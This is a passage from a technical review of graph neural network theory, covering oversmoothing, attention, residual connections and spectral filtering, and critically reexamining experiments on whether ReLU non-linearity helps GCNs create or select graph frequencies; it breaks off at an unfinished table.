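Roth and Liebig's experiments do include ReLU. They trained networks with eight graph layers to fit the labels of nine datasets, with every edge weight learned. Networks with two unrestricted aggregation matrices per layer fitted all nine almost perfectly within 250 steps. Networks with one matrix needed many more steps and were often unstable, and adding channels did not help. On Squirrel, adding layers made fitting harder for the network with one matrix but hardly affected the network with two. These results are consistent with the theory, but training loss doesn't show which frequencies remained, and slow training can have other causes.

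### Attention

An attention model computes new edge weights in every layer, which raised hopes that it could avoid oversmoothing. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks*, prove that differences between nodes still vanish exponentially under four conditions:

- The graph is connected and not bipartite.
- The function that computes the attention scores is continuous.
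- The non-linear function satisfies σ(0) = 0 and 0 ≤ σ(x)/x ≤ 1 elsewhere.
- The products of the weight matrices stay bounded at any depth, even if every entry is replaced by its absolute value.

ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh, GELU and SiLU all meet the third condition, which lets the proof treat σ as multiplying each entry by a number between 0 and 1. The fourth condition keeps the features bounded, which keeps every attention weight above some positive minimum. Attention can therefore weaken an edge but never remove it, so every layer averages over the same edges.

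The fourth condition again limits the result. Even a single channel with a weight of 1.3 violates it, because 1.3^K grows without limit. The condition is stricter still for many channels, because it uses absolute values, so positive and negative entries can't cancel. With 200 channels and independent Gaussian weights of variance 1/200, which roughly preserve the length of a feature vector, the product of the absolute values grows about 11-fold per layer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this ordinary random initialisation.

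Roth and Liebig extend their result on relative smoothness to attention without bounding the weights, but only for networks with a single set of attention weights per layer and no non-linear function. *Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy* also reports experiments in which attention models oversmooth according to its broader measures.

### Large weights and saturation

Large weights can prevent oversmoothing if the non-linear function is bounded. In *Graph Neural Networks Do Not Always Oversmooth*, Epping, René and colleagues (2024) analyse networks with independent Gaussian weights whose variance is v divided by the number of channels. In their examples, σ is a scaled error function, an S-shaped curve with slope 1 at zero and limits of −1 and 1. For infinitely many channels, they can calculate how the similarity of every pair of nodes changes from layer to layer.

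If all nodes have identical features, they remain identical, because each row of Epping and colleagues' aggregation matrix sums to 1. The outcome depends on whether small differences between nodes shrink or grow. Near the identical state, one layer multiplies the squared size of a difference at frequency λ by

v q g(λ)²

Here q is the average squared slope of the non-linear function. If this factor exceeds 1 at some frequency above 0, small differences grow until the function's flat ends limit their growth, so the network doesn't oversmooth at any depth.

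On the ring, one setting of the aggregation matrix is identical to the GCN's. Slow waves start to grow when vq reaches 1.54, or v about 5.2, while the alternating signal does not grow until vq reaches 9. A network just past the transition therefore avoids oversmoothing by preserving slow variation, and aggregation still determines which frequency starts to grow first.

Epping and colleagues' simulations on random graphs with two communities show a similar pattern. At great depth, features differed more between communities than within them. In classification tests on such graphs, networks at the transition did best at about 15 layers. Networks with larger weights still classified nodes better than chance beyond 1,000 layers, but by then their output depended almost entirely on the graph rather than the input features.

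On Cora, the infinitely wide network's accuracy increased with depth up to about 100 layers, where it matched the original GCN. But each neighbour had a weight of only about 0.005 in the aggregation, so a paper with four neighbours took 2% of its new value from them in each layer. A hundred such layers therefore smooth far less than a hundred GCN layers.

These results are consistent with the earlier theorems, because Epping and colleagues show that the theorems' limits on the weights exclude the networks that avoid oversmoothing. But using larger weights to avoid oversmoothing depends on an activation function that saturates. ReLU has no upper limit and satisfies σ(cx) = cσ(x) for positive c. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight matrix by c therefore multiplies the output of K layers by c^K and leaves its average frequency unchanged. Scaling up the weights this way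 can keep the features from vanishing, but it cannot make them rougher relative to their size.

### Normalisation and residual connections

Deep networks often include normalisation layers, which recentre or rescale the features, and residual connections, the skip connections described earlier. *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs* (2024) proves for linearised networks that either one can also prevent the complete collapse of the features onto a single dimension.

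Repeated aggregation still favours low frequencies when this collapse is prevented. Suppose a normalisation layer on the ring subtracts each channel's mean after every GCN step and then rescales the channel. The subtraction removes frequency 0, so the slow waves at 0.293 become the strongest. If the input is the slow cosine plus the alternating signal, the cosine is about 6,700 times as large as the alternating signal after ten layers.

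An initial residual connection, which adds some of the original features in every layer, has a similar limitation. It prevents any component from disappearing, but the network remains a low-pass filter. If each layer computes 0.9SX + 0.1X₀, where X₀ is the input, the factor at each frequency approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.9g(λ)) as depth increases. The constant signal then keeps its full size, while the slow cosine keeps 36% and the alternating signal 8%.

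*Adaptive Initial Residual Connections for GNNs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) lets the strength of the initial residual connection vary between nodes and studies lower bounds on the Dirichlet energy, including for leaky ReLU. The energy is easier to bound from below with leaky ReLU than with ReLU, which can reduce it to zero. If leaky ReLU has slope α for negative numbers, the difference between two outputs is at least α times the difference between the inputs, so at least α² of the Dirichlet energy remains.

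In *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) calculate rates of oversmoothing in networks with random weights. They use a normalised measure, so that a decrease in the features' magnitude is not mistaken for smoothing. Their analysis relies on the multiplicative ergodic theorem, which describes the growth of long products of random matrices. They show that residual connections slow or prevent oversmoothing for several broad families of weight distributions.

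Oono and Suzuki had expected less from residual connections. They compared a GNN to a random walk, which converges to the same distribution even if the walker sometimes stays in place. But they noted that a report of successful 56-layer networks seemed to conflict with this intuition. The random walk has no counterpart to negative weights, and these can reverse which frequencies the filter favours.

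### Stability at each frequency

In a non-linear network, frequencies influence one another, so one cannot normally follow each of them separately. Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning*, get around this by studying small deviations from a state in which all nodes have the same features. They treat depth as time and describe each node's features h_i by

dh_i/dt = f(h_i) + Σ_j G_ij C h_j

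The function f is the non-linear update at each node, C mixes the channels, and G = S − I performs the aggregation. Suppose f is zero at the shared state, and let J be the matrix of its derivatives there. A small deviation from that state at frequency λ then evolves according to the matrix J − λC. The deviation grows if this matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part and decays if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts.

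Plotting the largest real part against λ gives one stability curve for the network. The graph only determines which points on the curve matter. For pure diffusion, the curve is −λ, so high frequencies decay fastest. But with two channels, let J have the rows (3, −3) and (5, −4), and let C multiply the first channel by 1 and the second by 4. On the ring without self-loops, the growth rates are:

| Graph frequency | 0 | 0.293 | 1 | 1.707 | 2 |
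|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure diffusion | 0 | −0.29 | −1 | −1.71 | −2 |
| Two-channel example | −0.50 | −0.51 | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.28 |

Only the waves at frequency 1, a middle frequency, grow. The node update and the aggregation are each stable on their own, so this growth comes from their combination. Biologists know this mechanism as a Turing instability, which can produce patterns such as spots and stripes.

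Zhu and colleagues build one network that amplifies a chosen band in this way and another in which all deviations decay very slowly. In their experiments, both were more accurate than strong baselines. The curve is valid only for small deviations, so it shows which frequencies start to grow but not what the features look like after the non-linear function limits their growth. It also assumes that f and C are the same at every depth, whereas an ordinary GCN has different weights in each layer.

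### Two to four layers

Most GNNs in practical use have only a few layers, so theorems about infinite depth have little bearing on them. Cora's limit of 1.0036 means that its most persistent component above frequency 0 loses about 0.36% per GCN step relative to frequency 0. After four steps, 98.6% of it remains, and halving it would take about 190 steps, so a shallow GCN on Cora is far from complete collapse.

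The filter still strongly affects other frequencies. On Cora, each step multiplies the highest-frequency component by about −0.5, so four steps leave 6% of it, and components at frequencies where the filter's response is close to zero almost vanish. On the ring, four steps leave 42% of the slow cosine and 1.2% of the alternating signal.

In a shallow network, the weights can reverse much of this. In the earlier two-channel example, subtracting one channel from the other still removes the slow cosine after four linear GCN steps, and multiplying the result by 81 restores the alternating signal to full strength. The same operation fails in a deep network because, after about 19 steps, the alternating signal is about 19 million times weaker than the cosine, a ratio beyond the precision of the 32-bit numbers that many networks use.

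Di Giovanni and colleagues also note that the features of a shallow network depend on many frequencies, not only on the one that dominates as depth increases. For such a network, their condition on the eigenvalues indicates which end of the spectrum contributes more. Cai and Wang point out that vanishing gradients and overfitting can also harm deeper networks, so a loss of accuracy with depth does not prove that oversmoothing has occurred.

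## The 2025 benchmark that tested whole networks frequency by frequency

Dong, Soga and colleagues (2024) tested what whole trained networks do to the spectrum, a question that theorems about single operations or infinite depth don't settle. In *Graph Neural Networks Are More Than Filters*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they dispute the common view that aggregation dominates how GNNs behave in the spectral domain. In one experiment, they trained a GCN to output frequencies that its input lacked. In the other, they compared 14 models on labels built from different parts of the spectrum.

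### A target made of missing frequencies

In the first experiment, Dong and colleagues kept the graphs of five datasets but replaced the node features with Laplacian eigenvectors from one part of the spectrum. They trained a three-layer GCN to produce the mean of eigenvectors from another part, and found that the energy distributions of the output and the target aligned. FAGCN, which can act as a high-pass filter, did about as well.

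On the ring, the equivalent task is to turn waves at frequency 0.293 into the alternating signal. The construction with four ReLUs proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training can find them. In the experiment, which used real graphs, training did find weights that move a GCN's output to new frequencies.

It is unsurprising that FAGCN did no better, because a flexible filter only scales each frequency by a better-chosen factor. Both networks have to get the new frequencies from somewhere other than the filter, so the task is a poor test of which filter is better.

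### Whether a linear network would have failed

If every node has the same degree, a linear filter must fail at this task, because a coefficient of zero stays zero. In real graphs, where nodes differ in degree, self-loops and biases can add small amounts of the missing frequencies even in a linear GCN.

Standardisation has a similar effect. Dong and colleagues standardise their input features, which normally means subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. On the three-node path, the signal (1, √2, 1) has all its energy at frequency 0. Subtracting the mean leaves a multiple of (−1, 2, −1), which has 97.1% of its energy at frequency 2. A linear network given this signal would already have the "missing" frequency in its input.

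The path is an extreme case. On a large graph, these side effects do little to help a linear GCN fit the target. Standardisation adds a multiple of the same constant signal, c, to every channel. After three linear GCN layers, this part of the input becomes S³c, and the biases of the three layers contribute S²c, Sc and c. These four fixed signals can't reproduce an arbitrary target on thousands of nodes. The leakage from self-loops is harder to bound because it differs from channel to channel.

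So a linear network would probably have done badly, but Dong and colleagues didn't train one. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the GCN's success is due to ReLU.

### Fitting, memorising and tending

The experiment also lacks a comparison with a network that ignores the edges, such as a perceptron. Several eigenvectors together work like coordinates. On the ring, the slow cosine and the slow sine place the eight nodes at eight different points of a circle. A perceptron with enough hidden units can assign any value to each point, so it can output the alternating signal without using the graph. If a perceptron matched the GCN on the real datasets too, the experiment would mainly show that weights and ReLU can fit arbitrary values, and that three aggregation steps don't prevent this.

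Dong and colleagues trained on most of the nodes for 2,000 passes through the data, which gives a network ample opportunity to memorise, and memorised values are enough to shift the energy distribution. Suppose a network on the ring has learned the alternating signal at six nodes and outputs zero at the other two. Its output has squared length 6, of which 4.5 lies at frequency 2. So 75% of the output energy is at the correct frequency, although the network has learned nothing that applies to the other two nodes. On any graph, if a network memorises the target at a share f of the nodes and outputs zero elsewhere, about a share f of its output energy points in the direction of the target.

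Comparing energy distributions is also more lenient than comparing values. Adding the alternating signal to the slow cosine gives the same distribution as subtracting it, but the two results differ at every node. This leniency is acceptable for a claim about frequencies alone, but a close match in energy doesn't guarantee a correct output.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show which frequencies a GCN favours when the task doesn't determine them. The ring offers a simple test. The constant signal and the alternating signal both equal 1 at the four even-numbered nodes, so either one is a perfect solution for a network trained to output 1 at those nodes only. The network's output at the odd-numbered nodes then shows which signal it tends towards. When most nodes are in the training set, few are left where such a tendency could appear.

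The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that a GCN can only produce smooth outputs, but not against the weaker claim that it is biased toward them.

### Selecting frequencies and creating them

Dong and colleagues cite two earlier works as signs that non-linear layers influence the spectrum. Neither supports this well.

In an image-filtering test, Balcilar and colleagues concluded that the GCN and GAT could produce low-pass effects but not band-pass or high-pass ones, although both networks had activation functions. They used no regularisation and trained for up to 3,000 iterations because they only wanted to test whether the networks could fit the targets. If non-linear layers could easily make up for an unsuitable filter, the GCN should have come closer to ChebNet.

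The GCN's failure to isolate frequencies that the image contains seems to conflict with the first experiment of Dong and colleagues, where a GCN produced frequencies that its input lacked. The difference in inputs probably explains this. Balcilar and colleagues gave each pixel a single feature, its brightness, and many pixels in an image have similar brightness and similar surroundings, so a GCN has to treat them alike. Eigenvector features can give every node its own coordinates, which makes any target much easier to fit. If this explanation is right, a GCN's ability to create frequencies depends heavily on how well its input distinguishes the nodes.

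The digit-recognition results of Balcilar and colleagues fit this idea. Besides the test with brightness alone, they ran one with each region's number of neighbours and one with both features. The accuracies, in percent, include:

| Input | Perceptron | GCN | GAT | ChebNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbours | 11.3 | 15.8 | 31.7 | 46.2 |
| Brightness | 12.1 | 11.4 | 62.6 | 91.1 |
| Both | 25.1 | 53.0 | 82.7 | 92.1 |

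The second feature raised the GCN's accuracy from 11.4% to 53.0% without changing its aggregation matrix, though ChebNet still led by 39 points. So the filter alone doesn't determine what the network can do, but the gain came from a richer input, not an added non-linear layer.

The other work is about graph distillation, which replaces a large training graph with a much smaller synthetic one. *Does Graph Distillation See Like Vision Dataset Counterpart?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from GCond, which adjusts the synthetic features until a network's training gradients on the small graph resemble those on the original, and then derives the edges from the features. The paper found that GCond shifts the energy distribution of the data. It measured this shift on a scale from 0 to 1, and synthetic graphs with a smaller shift tended to give better test results. The paper's proposed method,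 SGDD, uses the original edges as a guide, and in one comparison it reduced the shift from 0.46 to 0.18.

These findings concern the frequencies in the data, not what a network's layers do to them. In their theoretical argument, Yang and colleagues treat a GNN as a filter whose architecture determines which band of frequencies it passes. They call both the GCN and SGC low-pass filters, so the non-linear function that distinguishes the two models plays no part in the argument.

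Their results do include a comparison between the GCN and SGC, both trained on synthetic graphs made from four datasets by three methods. The GCN was more accurate in six of the twelve cases and SGC in five, with one tie. On SGDD's graphs, the GCN's lead ranged from zero on the social network Reddit to 3.0 points on YelpChi, a dataset of fraudulent reviews. Yang and colleagues had used SGC to produce SGDD's graphs for this test, which may have favoured SGC. Even so, the comparison shows little sign of a large, consistent benefit from non-linear layers.

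### Labels from each frequency band

In their second experiment, Dong and colleagues tested classification. They built labels from one frequency band at a time, trained 14 models on six datasets and plotted each model's accuracy against the band. Their main score is the area under this curve, which amounts to the average accuracy across the spectrum if the bands are equally wide.

Seeing what a filter does requires the scores for each frequency band, because an average hides the differences between bands. A model with accuracies of 90%, 50% and 90% in the low, middle and high bands has the same average as one with 77%, 76% and 77%, but only the first does much worse in one band than in the others.

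Class labels also can't represent a narrow band exactly. The slow cosine moved by half a node on the ring has all its energy at frequency 0.293. If its positive nodes form one class and its negative nodes the other, the labels +1 and −1 have 85.4% of their energy at 0.293 and 14.6% at 1.707. Turning a signal into classes is itself non-linear. A band's scores therefore measure how well a model predicts labels dominated by that band, not how it handles a single frequency.

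The accuracy curves tend to be V-shaped, with better results at the two ends of the spectrum than in the middle. Plain averaging over neighbours keeps both ends of the spectrum and removes the middle, rather than acting as a low-pass filter, so a model that relies on it should do worst in the middle. At frequency 2 on a regular graph, the neighbours' mean is the node's value with its sign flipped, which is as informative as the value itself. The GCN's self-loops lower the high-frequency side of the V but generally don't remove it.

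So good results at high frequencies don't show that a model has escaped its aggregation matrix. The matrix itself predicts some recovery there.

### The GCN and SGC in the middle band

The most direct test of the non-linear layers is to compare the GCN with SGC, its counterpart without them. If ReLU lets a network overcome the frequency limits of its filter, the GCN should clearly outperform SGC.

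In Dong and colleagues' main scores, SGC trails the GCN by about 0.95 points on average, which is within the reported spread. Such a small gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that non-linear layers largely determine how a network handles different frequencies, although the spread could hide a small real advantage from ReLU. The comparison also depends on how SGC was implemented. If several SGC layers were stacked with ReLU between them, the network would be close to a GCN, and a small gap would be meaningless.

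In the middle band, where the filter shared by the GCN and SGC is close to zero, these two models rank joint last. ChebNet ranks joint first with GraphSAGE, which has separate weights for a node's own features and those of its neighbours. The main text of the study describes the GCN as strong in the middle band, which contradicts the scores in the appendix.

The frequency responses explain both ends of this ranking. One of ChebNet's polynomials is 2λ² − 4λ + 1, which equals −1 at frequency 1, so it passes the middle of the spectrum at full strength. On a regular graph, a GraphSAGE layer that averages over neighbours has, for one channel and before its non-linear function, the response

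w₁ + w₂(1 − λ)

Here w₁ is the weight on the node's own value and w₂ is the weight on the mean of its neighbours' values. At frequency 1 the second term is zero, but the first still passes the component, multiplied by w₁.

ReLU can't always repair a zero in the GCN's response, because a standard GCN ends with an aggregation step. Any frequencies that earlier ReLUs create still have to pass through it. A ring of six nodes provides an exact example. Let nodes 0 and 3 belong to one class and the other four nodes to another:

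| Node | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | + | − | − | + | − | − |

Most of the energy of these labels, 89%, lies at frequency 1.5, where the GCN's response on a ring is zero. The last GCN step replaces each node's value with the mean of three consecutive values, h₋ for the node before, h for the node itself and h₊ for the node after. For the opposite nodes 0 and 3, the two means together include every node once, so

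y₀ + y₃ = (h₀ + h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ + h₅)/3

The sums y₁ + y₄ and y₂ + y₅ have the same value. Correct labels would require y₀ + y₃ to be positive and y₁ + y₄ to be negative, which is impossible. A final bias doesn't help, because it changes all three sums equally.

The proof does not depend on how the earlier layers computed h, so a standard GCN fails on this graph at any depth, with any weights and non-linear functions, even if its input contains the correct labels. A perceptron or GraphSAGE could copy those labels. A GCN with a perceptron after its last aggregation step could also succeed, because the perceptron's non-linear function would act after the filter.

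Exact zeros like this are uncommon on irregular graphs, but small factors have a similar effect. If the last aggregation step multiplies the useful component by 0.05, the earlier layers must make that component 20 times as large to compensate, while keeping other components from obscuring it. This is a plausible reason for the poor rank of the GCN in the middle band, and for the equally poor rank of SGC, which has no ReLU.

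APPNP applies a perceptron to each node, then aggregates repeatedly, mixing the perceptron's output back in at every step, much like an initial residual connection. If that output has a weight of 0.1, a frequency that aggregation alone would remove keeps a tenth of its size, so APPNP weakens such frequencies but never removes them. FAGCN multiplies the component at frequency 1 by c, whatever the sign of its learned coefficients. Neither model shares last place with the GCN and SGC, which fits the explanation. But FAGCN doesn't keep up with ChebNet and GraphSAGE, although its filter might seem flexible enough to, and it doesn't lead the middle band either. The cause could be training, the choice of c or the way its coefficients vary between edges.

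Dong and colleagues' preferred explanation, that non-linear layers and other components also shape a network's spectral behaviour, is compatible with these differences but doesn't predict them. ChebNet, GraphSAGE and the GCN all use non-linear functions but sit at opposite ends of the ranking, while the GCN and SGC sit together although only the GCN has ReLU. How a model aggregates, and whether it keeps a node's own features separate, matches the ranking better.

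The first experiment removes the target's frequencies from the input, so a network has to create them. The second is classification with real features, which rarely lack a frequency, so it is often enough to select and amplify what is already there. A network's strengths and weaknesses in the second experiment can therefore depend mostly on its aggregation matrix, even if the network can create frequencies, as the first experiment indicates.

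## How much non-linearity matters on real tasks

Real features rarely lack a frequency, so the ability to create new frequencies may matter little outside constructed tests. A simple way to check is to remove the non-linear functions from a network and compare its accuracy with and without them.

### A GCN without ReLU

Wu and colleagues made SGC by deleting the ReLU between GCN layers. Nothing then separates the weight matrices from one another, so K layers collapse into

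S…SXW₁W₂…W_K = S^K XW

where W replaces the product of all the weight matrices. The final softmax, which turns each node's class scores into probabilities, stays in place. S^K X contains no learned weights, so training amounts to logistic regression on smoothed features.

The comparison covered three citation networks and five collections of texts, in which documents and words are the nodes of one graph. The accuracies, in percent, were:

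| Dataset | GCN | SGC |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| Citeseer | 70.9 | 71.9 |
| Pubmed | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| 20NG (newsgroup posts) | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| R8 (news) | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| R52 (news) | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| Ohsumed (medical abstracts) | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| MR (film reviews) | 76.3 | 75.9 |

SGC outperformed GCN on five of the eight datasets, and no gap exceeded one percentage point. On 20NG, SGC trained in 19 seconds, while GCN took 20 minutes. On Reddit, a graph of 233,000 posts, a full GCN did not fit in memory. SGC reached an F1 score of 94.9, compared with 93.7 for FastGCN, a GCN trained on samples of the graph, and 96.4 for the attention model GaAN.

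SGC's class scores contain only those of the GCN's own frequencies that are already present in the features. Creating new frequencies inside the network was therefore unnecessary on these eight datasets, although converting the scores into classes can still add some.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a GCN's expressive power probably comes mainly from repeated aggregation. Equal accuracy is weak evidence for that, because the citation tests provided labels for only 60 to 140 nodes, too few to learn a complicated function reliably. A network could be far more expressive than SGC and still be no more accurate. Wu and colleagues attribute SGC's lead on Citeseer to its having fewer parameters, which reduces overfitting. The GCN also succeeded on NT and Maehara's concentric circles, where SGC stayed near chance.

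### What a linear network can fit

A linear network with an adjustable filter can do much more than SGC, whose filter is fixed. Wang and Zhang's theorem, mentioned earlier, shows that the model z = g(L)Xw, where g is a polynomial and w mixes the channels into one, can produce any output z if no eigenvalue of L repeats and the features contain every frequency.

The first step of the proof is to find a vector w for which the mixed signal Xw has a non-zero coefficient at every frequency. At frequency λ_i, this coefficient is x̂_i w, where x̂_i is the row of feature coefficients at that frequency. It is zero only if w is perpendicular to x̂_i, so each row rules out a set of vectors with one dimension fewer than the whole space. A finite number of such sets cannot fill the space, so a suitable w must exist.

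The filter then has to satisfy

g(λ_i) = ẑ_i / (x̂_i w)

at each of the n frequencies. Because the frequencies are all different, a polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through all n points.

On the three-node path, for example, let the input be (1, 0, 0) and the target (0, 0, 1). Both have the coefficient 1/2 at frequencies 0 and 2, but at frequency 1 the input has 1/√2 and the target has −1/√2. The filter must therefore equal 1, −1 and 1 at frequencies 0, 1 and 2. The polynomial 2λ² − 4λ + 1 takes these values, so it moves the 1 from one end of the path to the other.

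The theorem concerns fitting a known output on one fixed graph. On Cora, the polynomial would have 2,708 coefficients, one for each node. With that many, it could match random labels as easily as real ones, so a perfect fit would not show whether it can predict the labels of unlabelled nodes. The polynomial also depends on the graph's exact eigenvalues, which differ on other graphs.

When Wang and Zhang replaced the real features with random ones, their model's accuracy on Cora fell from 89.0% to 23.5%, even though random features almost surely contain every frequency, as the theorem requires. Random features contain no information about the labels. Their coefficients also change sign irregularly from one frequency to the next, so even a simple target needs a polynomial whose degree grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and the model in the test had degree 10.

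### JacobiConv with and without ReLU

That model, JacobiConv, builds its filters from Jacobi polynomials. Wang and Zhang tested it on the ten datasets where they had found no missing frequency. It beat five non-linear models, including the GCN, ChebNet and APPNP, on nine of them. The exception was the actor network, where BernNet reached 41.8% and JacobiConv 41.2%.

The lead over the best competitor was below one point on four of the nine datasets. It was largest on Squirrel (6.0 points) and Chameleon (5.9), the two datasets with duplicate nodes. Wang and Zhang also took their competitors' results from an earlier paper, so the models did not receive the same tuning.

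The choice of polynomials also affects accuracy. A linear model built from plain powers of 1 − λ reached 37.9% on Squirrel, and one built from Chebyshev polynomials reached 56.7%. Both can represent the same filters, so the 19-point gap must come from training. With plain powers, changing one coefficient shifts the best values of the others, which slows gradient descent. Polynomials that are orthogonal with respect to the signal's energy distribution avoid this. A linear model can therefore beat a non-linear one because its filter is easier to train.

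A cleaner comparison keeps JacobiConv's filter and replaces the linear map before it with a two-layer perceptron containing a ReLU. This lowered accuracy on all ten datasets, by 4.4 percentage points on average. The drops of 13.7 points on Squirrel and 9.8 on the shopping network Photo are very uncertain, because the non-linear version's confidence intervals there are about ±7 and ±8 points. Without these two datasets, the average drop is 2.6 points.

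Wang and Zhang suggest that the extra parameters caused overfitting, but there were probably too few of them to cause much. The perceptron's hidden layer was only as wide as its output, so on Cora, with 1,433 features and seven classes, the second layer adds 49 weights to the linear map's roughly 10,000.

The narrow layer is a more likely cause. ReLU discards the negative values of the layer's seven hidden units, and a unit that is negative at every node stops learning. Failed training runs of this kind would also explain the wide confidence intervals. When Wang and Zhang added a skip connection around the ReLU, the average loss shrank to 2.9 points, as one would expect if the ReLU had been blocking useful information. The experiment shows that JacobiConv works well without non-linearity, but it is poor evidence that non-linearity hurts in general, because a wider hidden layer might have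 done no harm.

### Creating frequencies with a linear filter

Removing ReLU takes away two things at once, non-linearity and frequency creation. Gama and colleagues separate them with node-variant filters, which give every node its own coefficients:

y = Σ_k diag(h^(k)) S^k x

Here h^(k) lists the coefficients that the nodes apply after k aggregation steps. The filter is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output, but it can still create frequencies that the input lacks. On the ring, applying the coefficients 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on without any aggregation moves the slow cosine from frequency 0.293 to 1.707.

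Gama and colleagues' main task was to decide whether Jane Austen wrote a passage of about 1,000 words. The graph has 189 nodes, one for each function word, such as "the" or "of", and 9,812 edges based on how often Austen used two words close together. Each passage is a graph signal that gives the frequency of each function word. They used 1,464 passages for training and validation and 78 for testing, half of them by Austen, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

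A linear filter that cannot create frequencies did considerably worse than a GNN with ReLU. Replacing the ReLU with a learned node-variant filter matched the GNN's performance. A third linear model, with a node-variant filter designed to imitate ReLU, performed about halfway between the first filter and the GNN.

For 11 of 21 authors, including Austen, the learned node-variant model and the GNN performed about equally well and beat the ordinary linear filter. For seven authors the node-variant model beat the GNN, and for the other three all the models performed similarly. Gama and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from frequency creation, and not necessarily from non-linearity. That conclusion would fit the stability argument, since Austen's word frequencies have a large high-frequency component.

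The architecture undermines this conclusion. After the filter, every model has a linear output layer with a separate weight for each word. Graph filters are almost always invertible, so an ordinary filter followed by this layer can already compute every linear function of the 189 word frequencies. Adding a node-variant filter between the two does not enlarge this set of functions, whatever graph frequencies it creates.

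The gap between the two linear models must therefore come from training. Gama and colleagues trained all the models with the learning rate, number of channels and filter length that worked best for the learned node-variant model on the test set. That model also has 756 coefficients per filter, compared with four in an ordinary filter. Extra parameters can make training faster or steadier even when they don't let the model represent any new functions. The experiment does establish that a linear model can match a GNN with ReLU on this task.

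A second task was to predict a user's rating of one film from ratings of others, on a graph of 250 films. The models' errors differed by at most about 1.5%. Gama and colleagues attribute this to the lack of high frequencies in the ratings. But the model also takes its prediction from a single node, where a node-variant filter is equivalent to an ordinary filter with that node's coefficients. So creating frequencies could not have helped the linear model on this task, whatever the ratings looked like.

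Gama and colleagues warn that their analysis doesn't carry over directly to node classification, where each training example is a single node rather than a whole signal. Each feature channel is still a graph signal, but a node-variant filter would be awkward to train. If it came last in the network, its coefficients at unlabelled nodes would not affect the training error.

### How informative the features are

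*Understanding Non-linearity in Graph Neural Networks from the Perspective of Bayesian Inference* (Wei, Yin and colleagues, 2022) uses a statistical argument to predict when non-linear aggregation should help node classification. It analyses random graphs with two equally likely classes, where two nodes share an edge with probability p if they are in the same class and q if they are not. Each node's features come from a distribution that depends on its class.

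Let ψ(x) be the logarithm of how much more likely the features x are under class +1 than under class −1. To classify node v from its own features and those of its neighbours, Wei and colleagues derive the score

ψ(x_v) + Σ_u φ(ψ(x_u))

where u runs over the neighbours and the sign of the score gives the class. With a = log(p/q), the function φ is

φ(t) = ReLU(t + a) − ReLU(t − a) − a

If p is greater than q, φ leaves values between −a and a unchanged and clips values outside that range. If q is greater, φ also reverses the sign, which suits heterophilic graphs.

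The cut-off is there because an edge gives only limited evidence about a node's class. If p = 3q, even a neighbour whose class is certain gives only 3 to 1 odds that v has the same class, which corresponds to a = 1.1. For example, if v's own features give a score of −3 and its only neighbour has a score of 10, adding the two gives 7 and puts v in class +1. The cut-off reduces the neighbour's score to 1.1, so the total becomes −1.9 and v is put in class −1.

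This rule finds the jointly most probable labels for a node and its neighbours. Finding the most probable label of the node alone requires summing over the neighbours' possible labels, which replaces φ with a smooth curve that has the same limits.

For Gaussian features, the benefit of non-linearity depends on D, the distance between the class means in standard deviations. The scores ψ have means of ±D²/2 and a standard deviation of D. If D is 0.1 and p = 3q, scores almost never reach the cut-off, so φ acts like a linear function. If D is 4, about 97% of scores exceed it in magnitude. But a classifier that ignores the graph is then already 97.7% accurate, so better aggregation can correct few errors.

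Wei and colleagues make this precise for graphs that grow without limit. They compare signal-to-noise ratios, defined as the squared difference between the two classes' mean scores divided by the variance within a class. As long as D stays bounded, the non-linear rule and the best linear rule have ratios of the same order. If D is much smaller than |a|, the two ratios become equal. The non-linear rule gains an ever larger advantage only if D grows with the graph. The result holds under both homophily and heterophily.

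Simulations agreed with the theory. With weakly informative features, the accuracies of the linear and non-linear rules differed by less than 0.15 percentage points on graphs of at least 100,000 nodes. The differences were largest when the features were informative and the edges were not. Part of that gap comes from a poorly chosen linear rule, which gave neighbours a fixed weight of 1 or −1, although a weight of zero would be best when edges carry no information.

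Tests on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed also showed clear gaps between linear and non-linear models only when the features were very informative. Wei and colleagues kept the citation links but generated the features themselves, so the tests don't show how informative real features are.

With features drawn from Laplace distributions, which produce more extreme values than Gaussian ones, ψ became non-linear. A non-linear ψ improved accuracy even when the features were weak, while the cut-off on neighbours' scores mattered only when the features were strong. Non-linear processing of each node's own features can therefore help even when non-linear aggregation does not, which matches the design of APPNP.

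The function φ acts on each value separately, so it creates frequencies as ReLU does. But its benefit here comes from limiting the influence of overconfident neighbours, and the proof doesn't involve frequencies.

### Removing frequency bands

Grinsztajn, Preux and Oyallon (2021), in *Low-Rank Projections of GCNs Laplacian*, kept the ReLU and removed frequencies instead. They started from a GCN whose aggregation matrix has the response 1 − λ/2 and set this response to zero outside a chosen band in every layer.

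On Cora and Citeseer, keeping only the lowest frequencies, less than 10% of the total, barely reduced accuracy. Removing the low frequencies caused a large drop, even with two layers. Deeper GCNs tended to improve when the high frequencies were removed, though they remained less accurate than shallow ones.

A standard GCN ends with an aggregation step, which removes any high frequencies that an earlier ReLU creates. The first aggregation step removes the high frequencies of the input before they reach a ReLU, so ReLU cannot turn them into low ones. The high accuracy on Cora and Citeseer therefore shows that these tasks do not need ReLU to create high frequencies or to turn them into low ones, although it might still help by mixing the low frequencies with one another.

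Pubmed was different, as the GCN needed almost the whole spectrum to recover its original accuracy. A second experiment suggests why. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained perceptrons with and without the Laplacian's low-frequency eigenvectors as extra features. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
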